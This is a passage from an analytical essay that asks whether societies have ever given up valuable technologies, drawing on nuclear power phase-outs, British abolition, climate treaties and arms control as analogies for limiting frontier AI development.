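If output ended up 0.1% lower after 45 years, as the direct estimate implies, annual growth fell by about 0.002 percentage points, too little to detect. The indirect benefits would have to be many times larger than the direct ones to make the slowdown large. They could be, since cheap power might have led to industries that nobody has thought of. But even if counting indirect benefits tripled the estimated loss, as it roughly did for American railways, the loss would still be small. Americans spend about $400 billion a year on electricity, less than 2% of output, so even halving its price would directly save less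 than 1% of output.

Americans lost little by giving up nuclear power, which supports Heninger against people who think that stopping a promising technology must lead to ruin. But if the case is also meant to show that societies will give up enormous gains, the small loss makes it weak evidence.

Readers who commented on Heninger's essay mostly criticised its comparison of nuclear power with AI. One pointed out that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, whereas a company can train an AI model and start selling it within a year, so politicians would see the gains from AI before they had to decide on a limit. The same reader thought that memories of Hiroshima and the Cold War had made the public unusually afraid of anything nuclear. Another complained that Heninger had left out bans that failed, such as those on alcohol and drugs, and suggested that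 they failed because people can make both in secret with few resources, which isn't true of a reactor. Heninger thinks AI training is more like a reactor in this respect, because it needs a lot of specialised hardware from a few suppliers.

### The reversals since 2022

If people accept a restriction because the technology has good substitutes, they should want to end it when the substitutes get worse. Europe has been a test of this since 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off much of Europe's gas supply. The war in Iran then pushed up energy prices again.

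Belgium has gone furthest in reversing its phase-out. A 2003 law required it to close all seven of its reactors by 2025. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government asked the French company Engie, which owns the plants, to keep two of them running until 2035. Engie agreed in 2023. According to Mediafax's account of a Financial Times report, it was reluctant because it wanted to leave the nuclear business. Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025, but two more reactors closed that autumn because nobody had prepared to keep them open.

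On 30 April 2026 the Belgian government and Engie announced talks on a state takeover of all seven reactors and stopped dismantling the closed ones, as The Brussels Times reported in *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*. Workers had been due to remove vital control equipment from one of the closed reactors within weeks. The talks have since missed two deadlines and now have until 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). In October Prime Minister Bart De Wever had draft laws ready to force a sale, The Brussels Times reported. Engie would rather be rid of the reactors, but the government now thinks it needs them.

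Italy's Senate approved a return to nuclear power on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law doesn't authorise anyone to build a reactor. It gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The minister responsible expects the first plants around 2033–2034, according to the Greek site myportal.gr. That is optimistic for small reactors, which no company has yet shown to be commercially viable. An opposition senator quoted by the news site stol.it replied that Italy will go on burning gas in the meantime.

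The Italian government expects nuclear power to save €17 billion in decarbonisation costs by 2050, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Over 25 years that is only about 0.03% of Italian output a year. In a June poll 51% of Italians supported the restart, but most didn't want a plant near their homes.

Elsewhere the picture is mixed:

- Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and had restarted 14 by 2025. In February of that year the government dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible.
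- South Korea adopted a phase-out in 2017 and abandoned it in 2022.
- Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum wanted to restart the plant, but too few people turned out for the result to count.
- Swiss voters banned new reactors in 2017 while letting the old ones run. In August 2025 the government proposed lifting the ban.
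- Spain still had a timetable in 2025 for closing its reactors by 2035, although the owners of the plant due to close first had asked for more time.
- Germany postponed its last closures by three and a half months during the gas crisis, then went ahead.

Restrictions on nuclear power tended to weaken when energy became scarcer, but not everywhere. Germany had as much reason as Belgium to keep its reactors and closed them anyway. Its government included the Greens, for whom opposition to nuclear power was close to a founding principle.

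Gas seems to have mattered more than data centres, at least in Europe. Belgian ministers talk about prices, security of supply and imported fuel. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, cited data centres and AI as reasons to expect higher demand, but she also mentioned import dependence and energy crises. Data centres have played a larger part in the United States, where Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island.

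The reversals have also been slow, because a closed reactor loses its staff and its licence, and eventually its equipment. Italy passed its law 39 years after the referendum and still has no reactor it could restart. These losses make a phase-out hard to reverse even when policy changes. A limit on training AI models would be easier to reverse, since the chips could go on running existing models and a developer could return them to training fairly quickly.

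### The countries that never stopped

Nuclear power has never been restricted worldwide. Treaties limit the steps that lead most directly to a bomb, such as enriching uranium, but none requires a country to give up reactors. France had little oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis its government launched a huge reactor-building programme without consulting parliament. France had many protesters too, but they achieved much less. The country now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. China is building more reactors than any other country, and India is also building many.

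Germany, Italy and Austria therefore acted alone, while their neighbours kept using nuclear power. This is evidence against the view of Suleyman and Bhaskar, who can't imagine states giving up something valuable unilaterally. But R, the countries' loss to rivals, was close to zero. France earned money by exporting electricity, but having more reactors gave it no power over Germany. Many governments expect R to be large for AI.

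Heninger argues that American regulation slowed nuclear research everywhere, because innovation clusters in a few places and rarely moves elsewhere when a government suppresses one of those clusters. His evidence is that countries building reactors today still use basic types from before 1970. Two of the most novel reactors are in China. One is a small experimental molten-salt reactor modelled on an American experiment that ended in 1969. The other, which began producing power in 2021, descends from a German reactor that closed in 1988. Both fit his claim that the field stalled for decades when the leading countries lost interest, and they also show that China, which was outside the restriction, picked up designs abandoned elsewhere.

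## Has an economically central good ever been given up?

The estimates for nuclear power all put the loss below 1% of national output, so the phase-outs don't show whether people will give up something more important to the economy. Two larger cases are slavery in the British Empire and fossil fuels. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and ended slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies in the 1830s. Governments have tried to limit fossil fuels since the 1990s, with much less success.

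Slavery was an institution and a crime, not a technology. "Value" here means only what slavery was worth to the British people who profited from it, because counting the harm to the enslaved people would show an enormous loss. The case still matters because the objection is about whether people can lose a system they profit from, and planters had found no other way to grow sugar as cheaply. One difference is that abolitionists could point to people who were already suffering, while much of the harm feared from frontier AI has not happened yet.

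The slave system was a large part of the British economy. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, report that British ships carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805. British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and the West Indian crop was worth about 4% of Britain's national income. That figure is in the same range as the lower estimates for American railways, although the value of a crop isn't the same as the loss from doing without it. Denmark had ended its slave trade a few years before Britain did, but that trade hardly mattered to the Danish economy.

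### Were the sugar colonies already failing?

Historians have long argued over whether the West Indian economy was in decline when Parliament acted, which is the objection's first premise applied to slavery. *Rethinking the fall of the planter class* (Petley, 2012) traces the argument to Lowell Ragatz, an American historian who claimed in 1928 that the older sugar islands had been heading for ruin since the 1760s because their farming was wasteful and they depended on a protected British market.

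Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, built on Ragatz's work in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that American independence began an unbroken decline in the islands by exposing how outdated their system of protected trade had become. In his account, British capitalists turned against slavery once it had stopped being useful to them, and the new industrialists helped to destroy it because they wanted free trade and found the planters' monopoly a nuisance.

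Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), whose title is his word for killing a healthy branch of commerce. Using trade figures from the years of the abolition debates, he found that West Indian production and trade were growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape agree and note that the West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–07.

The case for decline rests on exhausted soil, rising costs, debts and bankruptcies. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggests that conditions on older, smaller islands such as Barbados may have shaped the popular picture more than those in the richer frontier colonies did. The reviewer also thinks Drescher should have separated the planters' profits from the defects of the colonies' economies, but concludes that after a decade of debate, *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis.

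Most historians still side with Drescher. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, says that recent historians tend to reject the idea of hardship in the West Indies, but he disagrees with them, arguing that a glut of sugar had cut planters' profits shortly before 1807. Both claims could be true, since a record crop pushes prices down, so a planter can ship more sugar than ever and earn less from it. But a few bad years don't make a business marginal, and the planters and their allies had resisted abolition for almost two decades, which suggests that they expected the trade to stay profitable.

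According to Petley, newer research shows that slaveholders were among the richest people in the empire and could adopt more efficient methods. Much of the debate is now about why opposition to slavery grew when it did. Petley cites Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that the American Revolution started a wider argument about how Britain ran its empire and made opposing slavery look praiseworthy.

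The first premise therefore looks wrong for the slave trade in 1807. It is somewhat more plausible for slavery itself in 1833, partly because the 1807 ban had cut planters off from new labour. Rebellions by enslaved people had also made slavery riskier for owners. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. It proposes that revolts reduced the market value of slaves, so owners had less to lose. If so, the 1807 ban and the revolts both made it easier to pass abolition in 1833.

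### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade, including emancipation, cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year on average from 1808 to 1867. They compare this with foreign aid from rich countries, which averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that the recipient had to spend in the donor country. Their estimate has eight parts:

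| Source of loss | Share of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

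These add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the 0.17% for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that row out of the total to avoid counting some sales twice. They don't explain the difference or show how they calculated each row.

About three-quarters of the total is lost business. If those rows measure lost sales, they overstate the damage, because merchants could move their ships and money into other trades. The remaining costs, which are patrols, compensation, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices, come to only 0.46% a year, and part of that was a transfer to planters, many of whom lived in Britain. The cost may therefore be closer to half a percent than to 2%. That is still more than the estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out, and Britain paid it for much longer.

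About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak around 1850. The patrols freed some 150,000 people but did not reduce the slave trade much. The largest drop came after Brazil passed a law against the trade in 1850, the same year British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships.

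Britain's competitors kept using slaves and took over much of its sugar market. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production fell by nearly 25% in the British West Indies and rose by more than 210% in competing slave economies. Britain's share of world production dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. The loss to rivals, R, was therefore large for the planters but smaller for Britain as a whole. The main competitors, Cuba and Brazil, were no military threat, and Britain had the world's strongest navy. However, its patrols against the slave trade caused serious disputes with France and the United States.

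Britain also kept importing slave-grown cotton, the crop its industry needed most. Until the American Civil War, Lancashire's mills got most of their raw cotton from plantations in the American South. They had no comparable supplier, and Parliament never stopped the imports. Italy later similarly kept importing nuclear power.

### Why Parliament accepted the loss

Kaufmann and Pape explain abolition through British domestic politics. Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who stood outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement. Many of them saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them at home, and they feared that God would punish the whole country for it, so the economic cost of abolition seemed unimportant to them. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade while acknowledging that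 they expected to lose exports to Africa.

The Dissenters were never a majority, so they needed help from politicians who cared less about slavery. In 1791–92, abolitionists sent Parliament petitions signed by about 390,000 people, equal to almost a fifth of the adult men in the country. The aristocrats who ran Parliament were under pressure to reform it and to give Catholics equal rights, and abolition was a safer concession because most of its effects would be overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll". Unlike ordinary vote-traders, the activists offer nothing in return except credit for supporting a popular cause.

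After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters and often decided which party won. Slavery's defenders had far less influence than their wealth would suggest. They had an estimated 20 to 36 firm supporters in the House of Commons around 1800, and 12 to 19 in 1833. Parliament still gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, over the objections of most abolitionists, because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent for taking property. The enslaved people got nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

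British voters supported the naval campaign for decades, but their willingness to pay had limits. Until 1846, import duties kept cheaper slave-grown sugar out of Britain, at a cost to consumers of more than £5 million a year. In 1841, abolitionists helped bring down a government that had tried to equalise the duties. Five years later, after a popular campaign for cheaper sugar, Parliament equalised them, which increased the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil.

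### The American South

Slavery in the United States ended only through a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Kaufmann and Pape think abolitionists had no peaceful way to end it. A national ban would have required a constitutional amendment ratified by three-quarters of the states, and slaveholders had far more wealth and political power than the West Indian planters had in London.

In 1860 Southern slaveholders held almost four million people, whom they valued at around $3 billion, or well over half of a year's American output. Britain's compensation to slaveholders was 5% to 6% of one year's national income, although it did not cover the full market value of the people freed. The United States would therefore have found a buyout on the British model much harder to afford.

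Money wasn't the only obstacle. In 1861 President Lincoln drafted a plan to compensate the slaveholders of Delaware, which had fewer than 2,000 enslaved people left, but the state's legislators would not take it up. Slavery was by then marginal to Delaware's economy, so the size of the loss doesn't easily explain their refusal. White supremacy and the fear of setting a precedent probably mattered more.

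If the objection is right, Britain should have found slavery easier to give up than the South did, and it did. But the two places also differed in who made the decision. Jamaica's planters depended on a Parliament thousands of miles away, while Southern slaveholders ran their own state governments and could raise armies.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Fossil fuels are central to the economy. The closest comparison with a more replaceable good is with CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol restricted in 1987. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 restricted greenhouse gases, including those from fossil fuels. Both treaties cover long-lived gases that cause harm worldwide. The US Senate approved Montreal unanimously in 1988. In 1997, before the Kyoto talks finished, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries.

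Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the difference by what each treaty would have cost the United States and what it would have gained. He takes the Montreal figures from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer:

| Effect on the United States | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
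|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,352 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from restricting CFCs even if it had acted alone, but would have lost from Kyoto even if every party had complied.

These numbers are very uncertain. The estimated benefits of Montreal depend on a forecast that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of Kyoto's cost range from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration expected Kyoto to add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill by 2010, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein thinks the industry's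 figures were wildly inflated. He argues only that politicians saw the treaty as a bad deal, and he warns against drawing general conclusions from two cases.

Judging by the table, the United States turned down Kyoto mainly because the harm it would prevent (D in the inequality) was so small. Kyoto would have cost the United States about 15 times as much as Montreal, but Montreal's benefits were about 300 times as large as Kyoto's. Kyoto's cost was also modest for an economy whose output Sunstein puts at $10 trillion a year. The $325 billion was about 3% of one year's output, for a treaty whose effects would last for decades. So although governments restricted the replaceable good and the United States refused to restrict the central one, the comparison supports the objection less than it appears to.

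D was small because the Kyoto treaty was weak. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It set no limits for China or India, and several countries accepted targets that they had already met. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions when it was already 30% below them. Governments presumably wanted easy targets because deeper cuts would have been expensive, so the centrality of fossil fuels probably did limit what negotiators were willing to propose. We therefore can't infer from Kyoto how the United States would have responded to an expensive treaty that prevented most of the damage.

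Magraw (2008), who led an environmental law organisation, replies that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, and how many more measures are needed to address it. This is the general-purpose problem again. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agree with Sunstein that a worldwide system of incentives would make emissions cuts cheaper, but doubt that it would change which countries benefit most. In the estimates Sunstein uses, the United States stood to suffer less damage from warming than most other countries, so cheaper cuts would still have left it with a small D.

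Sunstein expected most of the European countries in the Kyoto Protocol to miss their emissions targets. As a group, they met the targets in 2008–2012, helped by a deep recession and by permits bought abroad. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far above its limit. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto had no trade sanctions against countries that broke their promises.

### Fossil fuels since Kyoto

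Coal, oil and gas supplied about 86% of the world's energy in 1997 and still supplied a little over 80% in the mid-2020s. The world now burns roughly 50% more of these fuels than it did in 1997, and coal use set a record in 2024.

Some countries have stopped using coal for electricity. Belgium did so in 2016, Austria and Sweden in 2020, Portugal in 2021, Britain in 2024 and Ireland in 2025. Britain, which gave up the most, got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant 12 years later.

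The British government made coal more expensive in 2013 by introducing a national carbon charge. In 2015, when coal still supplied more than a fifth of British electricity, the government announced that it would close every coal plant by 2025. New offshore wind farms then had to sell power at well over twice the market price to break even, so the restriction came before cheap renewable power. But Britain already had plenty of gas-fired plants to replace coal, and much of the early drop in coal came from burning more gas, which is also a fossil fuel. The Canadian province of Ontario had closed its last coal plant in 2014, relying heavily on nuclear power and gas.

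Coal's share of American electricity fell from about half in 2005 to around 15% in 2024, without a national limit on carbon. Air pollution rules closed some plants, but coal lost its share mainly to a substitute, natural gas, which fracking had made cheap. Wind and solar power later took more of the market.

Solar and wind power became cheap largely because governments paid for them when they were expensive, as Drago pointed out. In the mid-2010s, German electricity customers were paying over €20 billion a year for renewable power, or about 0.7% of national output. Between 2010 and 2023, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% worldwide, and from onshore wind by about 70%. In the first half of 2025, growth in solar and wind power met all of the increase in world electricity demand.

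Governments have done much less to restrict fossil fuels where the substitutes are worse. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people use directly, and most of the rest comes from burning fuel in vehicles, furnaces and boilers. In 2023 the European Union agreed to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the rule after carmakers complained. Governments at the UN climate talks in 2023 agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels in energy, but two years later they couldn't agree on a plan for doing it.

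Governments generally paid to develop renewable power first, then restricted coal once they had another source of energy. No large country has yet given up a major use of fossil fuels without a workable replacement. This fits the objection fairly well.

### Speed, cost and who paid

Restrictions on slavery and fossil fuels have both been slow. British abolitionists set up their national committee in 1787. Parliament took 20 years to ban the slave trade and another 31 to free the enslaved people in its colonies, and the Atlantic trade lasted until 1867. Governments signed the first UN climate convention in 1992, and three decades later the fossil share of world energy had fallen by only a few percentage points. Britain phased out coal power in 12 years, which shows that one use of a fossil fuel can end much faster when replacements are ready.

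In both cases, the public accepted a noticeable but not ruinous cost. Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost somewhere between a few tenths of a percent and 2% of national income a year, and the cost of Germany's support for renewable power was in the same range. Neither case shows a country knowingly giving up a tenth of its income.

Taxpayers helped cover the losses of both British slave owners and German coal companies. The slave owners received £20 million. Germany's 2020 law to end coal power by 2038 provided about €4.4 billion for companies that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, and up to €40 billion for regions that depend on coal. A government can afford such a buyout only when the claims are small compared with the economy. The claims of British slave owners were small enough, but those of slave owners in the American South were too large.

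British abolition is a counterexample to premise 5, the claim that attempts to restrict something always fail when it gives its users large advantages they can't get any other way. Free labour could not match slave labour in growing sugar, yet Parliament banned slavery in its own colonies while competitors kept using it. An objector could answer that slavery isn't a technology, or that the premise still holds as a tendency. The fossil fuel record supports the second answer. But slave owners lost partly because they had so few votes in Parliament, and someone looking only at their profits would not have predicted their defeat.

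## Have states limited weapons central to their power?

Britain gave up slavery while its competitors kept it, but those competitors could not threaten its survival. Weapons are a harder test of premise 5 because a state that gives up a decisive weapon may lose a war to one that keeps it.

Governments have agreed to limit battleships and nuclear missiles while they considered these weapons the basis of their power. But the agreements mostly set how many each side could have, and very few states have given up such a weapon entirely.

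### Battleships

In 1921 most naval officers measured a country's strength at sea by its battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning more of them. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap 66 of them, totalling 1,878,043 tons, according to Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921). The United States would scrap 15 ships that it was still building, on which it had already spent $330 million.

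Five countries signed a treaty in February 1922, with a scrapping list about as long as the one Hughes had proposed. UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives these limits:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
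| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the British, American and Japanese navies, the three largest, in the ratio 5:5:3, which roughly matched their existing strength, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Somogyi and Blanton think money was the main reason governments agreed (*The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022). Voters were tired of military spending, and Britain feared an expensive race against the United States and Japan, whose economies the First World War had damaged much less.

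Japan accepted the smallest share of the three, but its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States also promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. A fleet loses strength far from its bases, so Japan's disadvantage was smaller near Japan than the 60% ratio implied.

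The United States probably gave up the most. President Wilson's 1919 building plan would have given it a larger navy than Britain's. But Congress might never have paid for all those ships, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it appears.

The treaty moved competition to other ships. Costlow (2022) points out in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that it allowed warships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number. Navies built many cruisers close to the maximum size and armament. They also built more submarines and turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty expressly allowed. The three large navies had used up most of their battleship allowance but very little of their carrier allowance. Somogyi and Blanton think this encouraged them to build carriers, which by the early 1940s mattered more than battleships.

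A conference in Geneva failed to limit the smaller ships in 1927. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, did limit them and extended the pause in battleship building to 1936. In December 1934, after conquering Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size.

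The battleship limits lasted almost 15 years, which counts against premise 5 if the premise means such restrictions fail quickly. The case also fits Colin Gray's claim that arms control fails once states want to fight. Japan's leaders abandoned the limits because they wanted a larger navy than the ratio allowed, not because they had caught someone cheating.

### Nuclear arsenals

The first proposal for governing nuclear weapons was to put them under international control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. According to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States already knew how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested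 one and would have had to stop before catching up.

Limits became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. In 1972 they signed two agreements. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. In 1974 they reduced this to one. They limited defences because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

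Both sides acted at least partly in their own interest. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Both still had bombers, submarines and longer-range missiles that could hit many of the same targets. The treaty therefore banned a class of weapons that had good substitutes, which fits the objection.

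The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2019. The United States had publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but stayed in for another five years. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that the United States typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles.

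Researchers estimate that the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Treaties explain only part of this fall. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 through parallel promises rather than a treaty, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for keeping them. A critic could also argue that the 20,000th warhead, unlike the first hundred, was not central to a country's power, because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from being able to do it several times over.

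New START, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the two countries extended it in 2021 for five years without conditions. Russia suspended its information sharing under the treaty in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. By then the INF Treaty and the treaties on observation flights and conventional forces in Europe had collapsed, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

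New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Satellites can still count missile silos, but without inspections neither country can easily tell how many warheads the other has put on each missile. American officials also want a new treaty to include China, which has far fewer warheads but is building more and has refused to join talks.

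### Why a cap is easier than a ban

When a state gives up a weapon, most of the harm to it comes from R, the loss to rivals who keep theirs. An agreed cap can avoid most of that loss. If two navies of 30 battleships each shrink to 15, their relative strength stays the same, while each faces half as many enemy guns and saves the cost of 15 ships.

A ban can also preserve relative position, but only if the weapon matters equally to both sides. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a much larger army in Europe than NATO, so abolishing all nuclear weapons would have left Western Europe more exposed. Negotiators could cap nuclear weapons without addressing that imbalance, because NATO would keep some to offset it.

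A ban is also harder to police than a cap. Ten hidden warheads would hardly change the balance against a rival allowed 100, but they would give a country a nuclear monopoly if everyone else had destroyed theirs. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) therefore concludes that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

Arms treaties are an imperfect guide to restricting an economically central technology. They show that rivals can sometimes solve the problem of R, but they provide much less evidence about whether anyone will accept a large loss of V − S, a technology's added value over its best substitute.

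### Countries that gave up the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Barnett and colleagues are right that international efforts did not stop the most determined states, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, out of dozens that could probably build them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five nuclear states, including the two superpowers, keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. The treaty allowed uranium enrichment and plutonium production as long as inspectors could check them. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading to other states.

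Maas's count of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes includes countries with very different reasons for stopping:

- Sweden studied a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s but decided that it would cost too much and make the country a target.
- South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure. Both depended on the United States for protection, so they had a partial substitute as well as a strong reason to obey.
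- Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. It was still far from a working weapon.
- South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.
- Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had no ally that promised to defend it with nuclear weapons, so it is a stronger counterexample than South Korea. But the threat that had led it to build them was fading, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in retreat. The white government also wanted to end the country's isolation and was preparing to share power with the black majority.

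Ukraine gave up about 1,900 long-range warheads, then the third-largest arsenal in the world. It could not easily have used them, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, and it would have lost Western aid and recognition by keeping them. In return it got financial help and a promise by Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. Ukraine probably underestimated how much it would later want a deterrent, and other governments have noticed this.

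### Limits that lapsed

If a weapon's value affects whether states limit it, we would expect states to abandon a limit when the weapon becomes more useful to them. This happened with aerial bombing. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit because he thought balloons were too inaccurate to be useful then but might later become precise enough to shorten wars.

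The ban on aerial bombing lasted only while aircraft had little military use. When governments met again in 1907, airships had improved and the Wright brothers had flown. The conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany and Russia, among others, did not accept it. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Belgian cities in 1914.

Landmines are a more recent example. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines designed to be set off by a person, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China did not. Six withdrawals from weapons treaties have taken effect since the start of 2025, all by European countries near Russia:

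| Country | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their troops needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO country, also cited the Russian threat. Lithuania defended its earlier withdrawal from the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives) by pointing to their use in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty, although the treaty forbids withdrawal during a war.

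Mines had the same uses as before, but these countries had come to see a Russian invasion as more likely. In the late 1990s an invasion had seemed unlikely, so most of Europe lost little by giving up mines. After 2022 the same treaty left these countries without a weapon that Russia was using on a large scale. Most members have stayed in the treaty, but most of those don't expect an invasion.

### The trouble with inspectors

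Under both the battleship and nuclear treaties, each side could also tell fairly well whether the other was complying, which had little to do with how valuable the weapons were. Coe and Vaynman think this ability to check compliance is the main difference between successful arms control and the far more common failures.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

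[p + t(1 − p)] × L ≥ p × G − c

where

- p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other state can respond.
- t is the chance that the other state detects an unfinished attempt.
- L is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses.
- G is what it gains from having the new weapon.
- c is the cost of the attempt.

A successful attempt also ends the deal, because the weapon then becomes known. If p is 10%, L is 10, G is 50 and c is 1, the deal holds when the other state has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating. The required chance rises to two in three if G is 80, and to seven in eight if G stays at 50 but p is 20%. So more powerful weapons need better monitoring, and so do weapons that a country can build quickly.

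The two states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites are good enough to detect cheating. Otherwise, they need inspectors, who may learn things that would help in a war. A deal is possible only if one state can safely allow the access the other needs to be reassured. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

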